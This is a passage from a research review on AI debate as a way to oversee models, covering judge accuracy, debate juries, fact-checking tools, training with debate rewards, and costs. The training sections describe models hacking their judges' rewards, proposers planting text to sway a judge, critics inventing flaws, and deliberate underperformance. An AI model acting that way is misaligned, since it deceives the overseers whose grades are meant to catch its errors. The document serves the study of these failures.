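GPT-5.2's gain is the only significant change among these models (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's loss after a debate (p = 0.068) was slightly smaller than its loss after a consultancy, when it fell from 84.4% to 76.6%, so the decline does not seem specific to debate.

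Suppose a judge starts out right on a share a of the questions, then abandons a share b of its right answers and corrects a share c of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − a)c − ab.

The human judges started at 41.3% accuracy, corrected 35.2% of their wrong answers and abandoned 10.5% of their right ones, for a net gain of 16 points (0.587 × 0.352 − 0.413 × 0.105). Claude Sonnet 4 also abandoned 10.5% of its right answers, but it corrected only 18% of its wrong ones. With their own rates unchanged, the human judges would have lost about 4 points if they had started at Sonnet's 85.3%, and Sonnet would have gained about 6 if it had started at 41.3%.

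Differences in starting accuracy therefore partly explain why people improve and models don't. The calculation is only a rough guide, because a knowledgeable judge's few errors are probably harder to correct. A fair comparison would need questions that people and models find equally difficult.

Smaller models did worse. Accuracy fell from 74% to 63% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 68% to 59% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 72% to 48% for Gemma-3-4B, although only Gemma's loss was significant. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, and Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. An experimenter who used only one order with such a judge could report a large gain or a large loss, depending on which side came first.

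### Judges who already believe something

To bring the models closer to the human starting point, Carro and colleagues also assigned them a general belief in the prompt, which was true in half of the cases. Accuracy before the debate then fell to between 50% and 54%. After the debate, accuracy rose significantly for GPT-4o (from 53.8% to 60.9%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50.3% to 60.1%), while the other three large models hardly changed on average.

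For GPT-5.2, that average combines two opposite changes. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 99% when the prompt gave it a true belief, but fell from 17% to 6% when the prompt gave it a false one, so the debate moved it further towards the belief it had been given. People who started with the false general belief instead became more accurate, going from 20% to 44%.

However, a belief assigned in a prompt is a poor substitute for a real one. Carro and colleagues instructed the model to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and disregard its general knowledge, but also to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. They acknowledge that a model that kept a false belief may have been following the first instruction. The results without assigned beliefs are a better guide to how a model would judge in practice.

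In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people with real and often strong beliefs. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half of the participants accepted the scientific consensus, and the other half thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

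| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. By the end, it led consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by 5 points among sceptics, though the 5-point lead was not statistically significant. The leads differ because consultants made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. When a consultant with the wrong answer contradicted a judge who had been right, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half of the time.

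The comparison also favours debate because the debate judges were more careful on average and had already practised. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The two groups had similar starting accuracy, but that measures their knowledge of COVID-19 rather than how closely they read an argument. The 7-point gain within the debates is better evidence for debate than the 10-point overall lead over consultancy, though less careful judges might gain less.

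Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of individual participants. In these roles, it judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters knew the judge's profile. The human judges reached 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile reached 69.8%. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, the accuracy of models with assigned beliefs was close to that of humans. One likely reason is that the prompts in that study stated a belief that practically implied the answer, so the models were less free to use what they knew.

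### Rhetoric and speaking order

An argument's style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates between two models about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which ties the judge's thinking to early information. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

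That figure may be higher than it would be for an average trick, because Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges. They also didn't have anyone judge from the story alone, so their results don't show whether people would have judged better without a debate. Recognising the trick seemed to help. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using the trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

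Accuracy was 63% when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The study used only four stories, and in each of them the same side always spoke first, so the gap may be due to two of the stories being easier rather than to speaking order. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by reversing the order of every debate.

### Juries of people and juries of models

In theory, a jury cancels out independent mistakes but preserves shared ones. Carro and colleagues tested this with people after their experiment by forming 72 groups of three, each made up of participants who had read the same debate. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge with a confidence of 90 would outvote two with 40 each. With this method, the share of groups with the right answer rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority, it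 rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, which is two fewer correct groups after the debate than with weighted voting.

Most of this improvement came from the debate rather than the vote. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate, so voting added roughly 4 to 7 points. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. In a separate condition with two to four people per chat room, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

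No design for a panel of model judges improved accuracy significantly after the debate. Most panels consisted of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs, split so that one side had a majority of one. The accuracy of three copies rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with a simple majority vote and from 52.5% to 55.3% with a weighted vote, and seven copies did not improve significantly more than three. Requiring the panel to agree after the debate lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

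Discussion after the debate did help panels whose seven judges were a mixture of different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The debate had lowered their accuracy from 61.3%, though not significantly, so debate and discussion together gained only 3 points. These panels also had varied personas, such as different religions and political affiliations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the personas from that of the models.

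The discussions mostly pulled judges towards the majority. In panels of three Sonnet copies, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right switched more often than those who were wrong, by 25.8% to 17.7% in panels of three and by 16.5% to 8.6% in panels of seven. These differences are not statistically significant, and they reversed in the mixed panels, where 11.1% of right minority judges and 27.8% of wrong ones switched in groups of seven. This is too little evidence to conclude that models generally find wrong answers more persuasive.

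A formula in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, helps explain why extra copies of a model add so little. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), the average of three judges' scores has a third of a single judge's variance, and the average of seven has a seventh. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.8, three judges still have 87% of that variance and seven have 83%. In *SLMJury*, where models judged whether an answer was right, the best jury of three scored 89.61%, while the best single judge scored 89.55% with a third of the computation. Those judges read no debates, but the same variance arithmetic applies to judges that do.

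### Letting the judge check a few facts

*Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (Marcellino, 2026) found that letting a judge verify a few of the debaters' claims can make the judge easier to fool. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Because the continents were invented, no judge could know the answers from training.

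Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and debated for three rounds, each arguing for a different answer. The judge saw only the debate. It could then check an assertion by asking another copy of the model, which had the description, whether the description supported it. That copy could reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest side won, by the number of checks allowed.

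| Judge | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Marcellino read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and wrongly with them, and found two kinds of error. In one, the judge checked a true or nearly true statement by the honest side, and the checker replied "no". For example, a judge asked whether the text said that a government had paid a fine "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed". The "no" made the honest debater appear to be lying. This kind of error accounted for about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

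In the other, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest side, received a "yes", and took it as support for the whole argument. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes were of this kind. A judge of the checkout fix described earlier could make the same error if it used its only check to confirm that all the tests pass. The answer would be true but would not reveal the lost discount.

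The first error is partly a flaw in the experiment, since a better checker would have distinguished a contradicted claim from one that the text doesn't cover. The debaters were also weak. Both Llama models are far behind current ones, and the dishonest side won only 6 of 318 debates (1.9%) when the larger judge decided without checks. Checking could therefore correct at most 6 of that judge's verdicts, and could overturn 312 correct ones.

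The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. At the 1.9% rate seen without checks, 39 debates would produce less than one dishonest win on average, so seeing no dishonest wins with 20 checks does not show that the checks helped. Marcellino's results are a reason to test a judge's checking tool before relying on it, but they don't show how many checks a stronger judge needs.

Checking answers can also mislead people. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), freelancers researched GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. After searching online, they became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4, but this brought no overall improvement. They had no opposing debater to point out what they had missed. But in a preliminary experiment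 by Recchia and colleagues, people who could consult GPT-3.5 and read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5 alone.

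## Training a model with debate instead of a direct grade

Most experiments so far have not used the judge's verdicts to train a model. A judge that works well on ordinary outputs can fail when a developer uses its verdicts as a reward in training.

### Why an accurate judge can fail in training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, and training makes the highly rewarded attempts more likely. If a judge supplies the reward, a wrong answer that the judge accepts is rewarded like a right one. Suppose a judge always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which the model gives once in 1,000 attempts. In a test on ordinary answers, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. But training makes that kind of answer more common, until the judge grades most answers incorrectly.

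Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this process with a small model learning maths. Before training, they calculated the "exposure" of each kind of wrong answer they were tracking:

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of answers of that kind, and f is how often the judge accepts them. With 256 answers per step, a kind that makes up 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest exposure.

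The judges could compare each answer with the correct one and were 93% to 99% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but this did not stop the model from exploiting them. On hard problems, it exploited one judge (97.9% accurate) in all three runs and a related judge (93.3% accurate) in only one. However, Lyu and colleagues had deliberately taught the model the wrong answers it used. The original model gave them only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts, too rarely for exploitation to start within 300 training steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw spreads once a model has found several, but not how often models find flaws unaided.

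Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, and the training method helps to explain why. The method, GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same problem. In a group of eight attempts of which the judge accepts a share q, training reinforces each accepted attempt in proportion to

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

An accepted attempt's weight in training is about 2.5 if the judge accepts one attempt in eight and 0.54 if it accepts six. A false acceptance can therefore affect the model more than four times as much on a problem it usually fails as on an easy one. This is a serious difficulty for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard problems.

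An answer that exploits the judge can look normal. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems, using judges that did not change during training. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. In another run, a stronger judge accepted a solution that was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. When Wang based the reward on the true answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model made no significant gain, so the judge was not the only thing limiting its improvement.

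Judges that reason before giving a verdict are harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a much stronger judge to check models trained against small judges. Models trained with a non-reasoning judge earned rising scores from it while their scores from the stronger judge dropped very low. For models trained with a reasoning judge, scores from the stronger judge also dropped, but by less. In a blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that a model trained hard enough will find the flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else prevents it. They propose using debate to prevent it.

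### Early attempts to train debaters

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of its Claude 2 model to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. It also trained the judge on the right answers, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained Llama-3-8B on the same kind of debate, using only a judge's confidence as the reward. The judge became 4 points more accurate as the debaters improved, but training consultants to be persuasive brought no such gain. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less. Arnesen and colleagues also tested which part of the debate helped:

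| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the results averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The consultants never saw each other's arguments, so rebuttals probably account for at most 2 of the 9 points between the first row and the last. Most of the gain came from giving the judge an argument for each answer.

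Both studies assigned each debater a side and measured whether the judge picked the correct one. A developer also needs to know whether the training improves the model's own answers.

### DeepMind's proposer, critic and frozen judge

Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and published the results in August 2026. They used competition maths problems with known answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training, which was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Each debate ran as follows:

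1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. The limit is 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the critic loses reward for exceeding it.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
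4. The proposer receives r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r.

Training adjusts the model in both roles and leaves the judge unchanged. Averaging eight votes makes the reward less noisy. If the judge has a 70% chance of accepting an answer, the standard deviation is 0.46 for a single vote and 0.16 for the average of eight.

After training, the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer from the debate. Kenton and colleagues compared this method with direct grading and with a program that rewards the true answer. With debate and direct grading, they used the true answers only to measure the results.

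They measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same counts for wrong answers. The MCC is 1 if the judge is always right, 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 if it is always wrong. The next table shows invented results for 1,000 answers at two points in training.

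| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 680 | 670 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 90 | 280 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 180 | 40 |
| Share accepted | 77% | 95% |
| Share right | 73% | 68% |
| MCC | 0.63 | 0.24 |

A developer who saw only the reward would think the model had improved. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

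### Accuracy held under debate and fell under direct grading

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 72.6% | Fell |
| Debate | 74.7% | Held |
| True answers | 77.3% | Held |

To put the gain from debate in proportion, Kenton and colleagues divide it by the gain from using true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%.

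Debate therefore recovered 45% of the performance gap between direct grading and true answers. This figure is imprecise because it combines three runs with direct grading, four with debate and only one with true answers. If debate's real peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered only 23% of the gap. The interval is also too narrow, because Kenton and colleagues counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

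The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without ground truth can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop there. Under direct grading, accuracy and the MCC fell while the reward kept rising, whereas under debate accuracy held and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. The 72.6% is therefore the best case for direct grading, and a developer who trained for longer would get lower accuracy.

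Some of this stability could come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. A direct-grading run at the lower rate would show how much this matters. To check whether the debaters were still changing, they paired proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Proposers improved until about 40% of the way through training and critics until about 25%, and neither clearly improved afterwards. This makes it less likely that debate only delayed the same decline.

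Under direct grading, the proposer learned to include text meant to influence the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained some. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the proposer did not develop the same habits, though it still skipped steps and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed.

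In a further test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. Accuracy started much lower but rose to about its usual peak with both direct grading and debate, and it again held up better with debate. This is a mild test, because a model can learn to ignore an instruction more easily than a goal it acquired in earlier training. The debate safety case must address the harder problem of a model that deliberately underperforms.

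### A weaker judge, and remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason before its verdict and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. Under direct grading, the model quickly exploited this judge. A critique slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and a rebuttal from the proposer slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the proposer became almost as accurate as it had with the normal judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, adding a rebuttal showed no benefit, much as in the tests on finished answers.

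The transcripts are less encouraging. Without a rebuttal, critics mostly bluffed, for example by inventing flaws, and the weak judge often accepted their claims. The rebuttals were aggressive too, but the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. Their test can't separate the effect of that gap from the effect of the judge's own ability, because they weakened the judge and left the model unchanged. Wang tried to separate the two with pairs of runs chosen in advance. In one pair, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if the gap were responsible. Wang had only 12 combinations of judge and model, too few to settle the question, and in all but one the judge was at least as large as the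 model.

DeepMind also tried pairwise comparison, with a reward of 1 for the solution that the judge preferred and 0 for the other. The model exploited the judge faster than under direct grading, because the judge chose partly on qualities other than correctness. Comparison also rewards a wrong answer when both answers are wrong. On a problem that the model solves 20% of the time, two independent attempts are both wrong 64% of the time, and one of them still receives full reward. Asking the proposer to write short, numbered steps didn't work either, as accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

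### Critics that fool the judge

Training also gives the critic an incentive to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, Kenton and colleagues found that critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored longer critiques. The proposer's accuracy collapsed. The researchers expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Word limits prevented the collapse, but they leave a critic less room to explain a subtle error.

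The reward gives the critic no reason to be honest about a correct solution. The critic receives 0 if it agrees and all eight votes go to the proposer, but 0.125 if it makes an unfounded objection that wins one vote. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to argue against every solution, but both kinds conceded less and less during training and ended up behaving the same way. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the critic was free to agree and had no such incentive to object, so their low rates of false objections may not carry over to a critic trained this way.

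In the blog post, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty mostly doesn't matter, since the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. This is reasonable as long as right answers still get higher rewards than wrong ones. For example, if a harsh critic lowers the average reward for right answers from 0.9 to 0.5 and for wrong answers from 0.6 to 0.1, the judge rejects many more right answers, but the difference in reward grows from 0.3 to 0.4, so the proposer has more reason to be right. But if the critic wins every time, both rewards are 0 and the proposer learns nothing.

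Kenton and colleagues report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, a problem that grew worse during training. They think the main difference between the two experiments is that Wells and colleagues' model had almost mastered the maths problems before training, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real errors to find, so false objections probably become its main way to win.

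DeepMind also trained critics on the true answers, with the proposer's solutions fixed. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for persuading the frozen judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suspect this was because the judge's votes were too noisy or because it changed its verdict too rarely.

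One alternative is to check the critic's objection with an external verifier instead of relying on a judge's opinion. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names the requirement that an output is most likely to fail, and the verifier checks it, so the critic gets no reward for inventing a flaw. The method did better than other training methods on factual writing and code, with less checking, and training the critic contributed to the gain. However, many agent tasks lack the verifier this method requires.

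Prover-estimator debate has barely been tried in training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that it collapsed into uninformative strategies, though their model had only one billion parameters.

### Selecting answers instead of training on them

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment imitated their effect in the selection experiment mentioned earlier. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each exchange by the probability it gave to "yes, the answer is correct".

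Selecting the best of n answers acts like a small amount of training on the judge's scores. If N answers are ranked from 1 (worst) to N (best), the chance that best-of-n picks the answer ranked k is

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers and n = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a random pick. Arcadia Alignment could raise n to simulate stronger training without generating new answers. It did the same for critics by favouring the critique that lowered the judge's score the most. The proposer then had to find an answer that scored well against those critiques.

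On coding problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique lowered the scores and raised accuracy. On formal proofs, a critique also reduced over-fitting to the judge. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, selecting by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by 20 points.

On code and puzzles, debate helped more than giving the proposer the same amount of extra reasoning, so the debate's extra text did not explain the gains. On formal proofs, the extra reasoning helped more than debate. Letting the judge reason before its verdict changed little on the coding problems, except that it improved accuracy when there was no critic.

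Selecting the strongest of ten critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Arcadia Alignment considers this inconclusive, because stronger selection made its estimates noisier, which could have hidden a small gain. On five of the ten coding problems, however, selection favoured critics that found an input that made the code fail, and accuracy improved. On another, even the strongest critics could not find such an input, and selecting them made the result worse.

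One of the successful critiques shows that a judge may check such an input only loosely. The program was meant to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours it returned 6, and the critic said the answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the second. The critic had found an input on which the program fails but miscalculated the correct answer, and the judge put the program's chance of being correct at zero.

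In a follow-up analysis posted under the study, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on coding problems with a rebuttal. A developer choosing among finished answers could therefore try several independent critiques before developing a better critic.

### Why a fixed critic helped in one study and not the other

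Arcadia Alignment got most of the benefit from a critic that was not optimised. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, however, frozen critics did no better than direct grading, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. The most likely explanation for the difference is that DeepMind's proposer had far more opportunity to adapt to its critic.

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already gives. If an answer that fools both critic and judge occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 50 has a 0.5% chance of containing one. A training run like those of Lyu and colleagues, with 300 steps of 256 answers, would produce about eight such answers, and rewarding each one would make the next more likely. In training, a trick learned on one question also carries over to others, while Arcadia Alignment selected answers to each question separately.

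DeepMind's results suggest that such tricks easily carry over to new problems. When the model was rewarded for matching the true answers, it did much better on its training problems than on held-out ones. The difference was smaller when a judge gave the reward, probably because a model can exploit the same flaw in a judge on many problems, while mathematical skill is more specific to each problem.

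A frozen critic falls behind as the proposer improves, whereas a critic that shares the proposer's weights can improve with it. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only when it grades better than the judge. A frozen critic could lose that advantage on the new kinds of mistakes that training produces.

The critics and tasks differed as well. Arcadia Alignment's critic was a strong model looking for errors in code, where a single failing input can prove an answer wrong. Kenton and colleagues say little about their frozen critics and give no figures for those runs, so a weak critic or an unsuitable prompt could also explain the failure. For now, an ordinary critic seems sufficient for choosing among a few dozen answers, but there is less reason to trust it through a long training run. Arcadia Alignment plans to compare its method with full training, which would test this directly.

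### What the training costs

The best-of-n study needed about 52,500 model calls per question. Arcadia Alignment puts the cost per question at roughly $500 for the debaters and $3 for the judge. Nearly all of that went to rebuttals, since 50 answers with 50 critiques each take only 2,550 calls, or about $24 at the same average price per call. The experiment mapped out many possible debates, so these figures don't show what a single debate costs.

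Kenton and colleagues give no dollar figure for their training runs. Debate took more steps than direct grading to reach its peak, and about half of the attempts in each batch trained the critic. Using one model as both proposer and critic needs half the memory of separate models, but learning one role may interfere with learning the other. After training, the proposer answers on its own, so debate doesn't add to the cost of each answer.

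## What a debate costs compared with a direct grade

Unlike debate used only in training, grading by debate costs extra on every verdict. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of an English word long, and charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. The cost of a verdict is the sum over every model call it requires:

cost = Σ (p_in × tokens read + p_out × tokens written),

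where p_in and p_out are the two prices. A direct grade takes one call. A debate adds a call for each speech, and each speaker has to read the output and all the earlier speeches. If L is the length of the request and output, n the number of speeches and a the length of each speech, then

tokens read = (n + 1)L + a × n(n + 1)/2,

tokens written = nw + v,

where w is what a debater writes per turn, including private reasoning, and v is what the judge writes. Setting n to 0 gives the direct grade. The private reasoning counts towards the bill even though nobody else in the debate reads it.

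### A long record and a short answer

The examples below assume speeches of 500 tokens, debaters that write 2,000 tokens per turn including their reasoning, and a judge that writes 500.

A direct grade of a 20,000-token agent record uses 20,500 tokens. Adding one critique raises the total to 43,000, or 2.1 times as many, because the critic and the judge both read the record. For a 300-token answer, a critique raises the total from 800 to 3,600, which is 4.5 times as many, mostly because the critic writes 2,000 tokens. The multiple for the short answer depends heavily on how long the judge reasons, and would fall to 2.2 if the judge also wrote 2,000 tokens. D3's one-round protocol uses 3.6 times the tokens of a single judge, which is in the same range.

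Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cheapest current Claude model costs $0.10 per million read and $0.50 per million written for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The table gives the cost of 1,000 verdicts when the same model fills every role.

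| Format | 20,000-token record, Fable 5.2 | 20,000-token record, Haiku 5.5 | 300-token answer, Fable 5.2 | 300-token answer, Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | $180 | $2.25 | $22 | $0.28 |
| One critique | $424 | $5.30 | $109 | $1.36 |
| Critique and rebuttal | $672 | $8.40 | $199 | $2.49 |
| Critique and two more rounds (five speeches) | $1,440 | $18.00 | $494 | $6.18 |

The multiples are slightly higher in dollars than in tokens because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens with both models, and debaters write a lot. Five speeches cost 8 times as much as a direct grade for the long record and 22 times as much for the short answer. On the long record, the speeches after the first critique add about $1 per verdict with Fable 5.2, though such speeches rarely changed the verdict in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

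In scalable oversight, the critic is usually stronger than the judge. With Fable 5.2 as the critic and Haiku 5.5 as the judge, a verdict on the long record costs $0.24. That is 108 times the price of a direct grade from Haiku, but only a third more than a direct grade from Fable, which costs $0.18. The comparison with Fable is the relevant one for a developer who trusts the stronger model.

A debate between two rival outputs costs more because both debaters and the judge have to read both outputs. With two records of 20,000 tokens and one speech per side, written simultaneously, a Fable 5.2 debate costs $1.15. Having the judge decide again with the order reversed adds only $0.35, or about 30%, because the speeches can be reused. If the debaters also speak again in the reverse order, the total cost doubles.

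Prompt caching makes the repeated reading much cheaper. The provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. On Haiku 5.5, storing text costs 1.25 times the normal reading price, and each later reading costs a tenth of the normal price. Caching lowers the cost of 1,000 verdicts on the long record from $5.30 to $4.00 with one critique, and from $18.00 to $9.50 with five speeches. This works only if the critic and the judge are the same model and the record comes before the instructions for each role. By default, the stored text expires after five minutes. Developers who can wait for results can combine caching with a 50% discount for batch processing, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*.

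Long prompts can undo some of these savings. Haiku's prices rise fivefold when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and adding a critique to a record just below that threshold can push the judge's prompt over it.

### Waiting time and reasoning effort

A debate is also slower than a direct grade, because speeches that answer each other have to run one after another. At its highest reasoning setting, Fable 5.2 takes about 232 seconds to begin its answer and then writes 103 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. At that speed, a direct grade takes about 4 minutes, one critique and a verdict take about 8, and five speeches and a verdict take about 24. Anthropic offers a mode that writes up to 2.5 times as fast for double the price. Judging a debate in both orders doesn't have to take longer, because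 the two judge calls can run at the same time.

The reasoning setting can affect the cost more than the format does. If Fable 5.2 reasons as fast as it writes, 232 seconds corresponds to about 24,000 tokens, or $0.95 per call, compared with only 500 tokens for a judge in the table above. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, gave that model the same drawing task at different settings. The lowest took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents, while the highest took just over 5 minutes and cost 3.4 cents, 36 times as much. A developer comparing debate with direct grading should therefore record the setting for every role. A direct grade at a higher setting may be better value than a critique at a low one.

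### How many matches a ranking needs

Ranking N agents by direct grading takes N grades per task. Having every pair debate takes N(N − 1)/2 debates, so doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of debates. Judging each pair in both orders with J judge models takes N(N − 1)J judge calls, or 270 per task for ten agents and three judges. Braun and Forell (2026) give this formula for comparisons without debaters in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*.

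Other designs need fewer matches. The last column shows the cost of ranking ten agents over 100 tasks with Fable 5.2, at the earlier prices of $0.18 per grade and $1.15 per debate. It doesn't include repeating each debate with the order reversed.

| Design | Grades or matches per task | 10 agents | 50 agents | Cost of 100 tasks, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | N | 10 | 50 | $180 |
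| Debates between all pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 45 | 1,225 | $5,200 |
| Sorting by debate | About N log₂ N | 33 | 282 | $3,800 |
| Four opponents for each agent | 2N | 20 | 100 | $2,300 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 9 | 49 | $1,000 |

Auto-Arena used the design with four opponents per agent to save money. A knockout is cheapest because each match eliminates one agent, but it mainly identifies a winner. The second-best agent may lose to the best one in the first round and finish level with the worst. The best agent may also lose. If the judge picks the better output 90% of the time, the best of eight agents wins all three of its matches only 73% of the time (0.9³). Running a separate knockout for each task, with new random pairings, and averaging the results reduces both problems.

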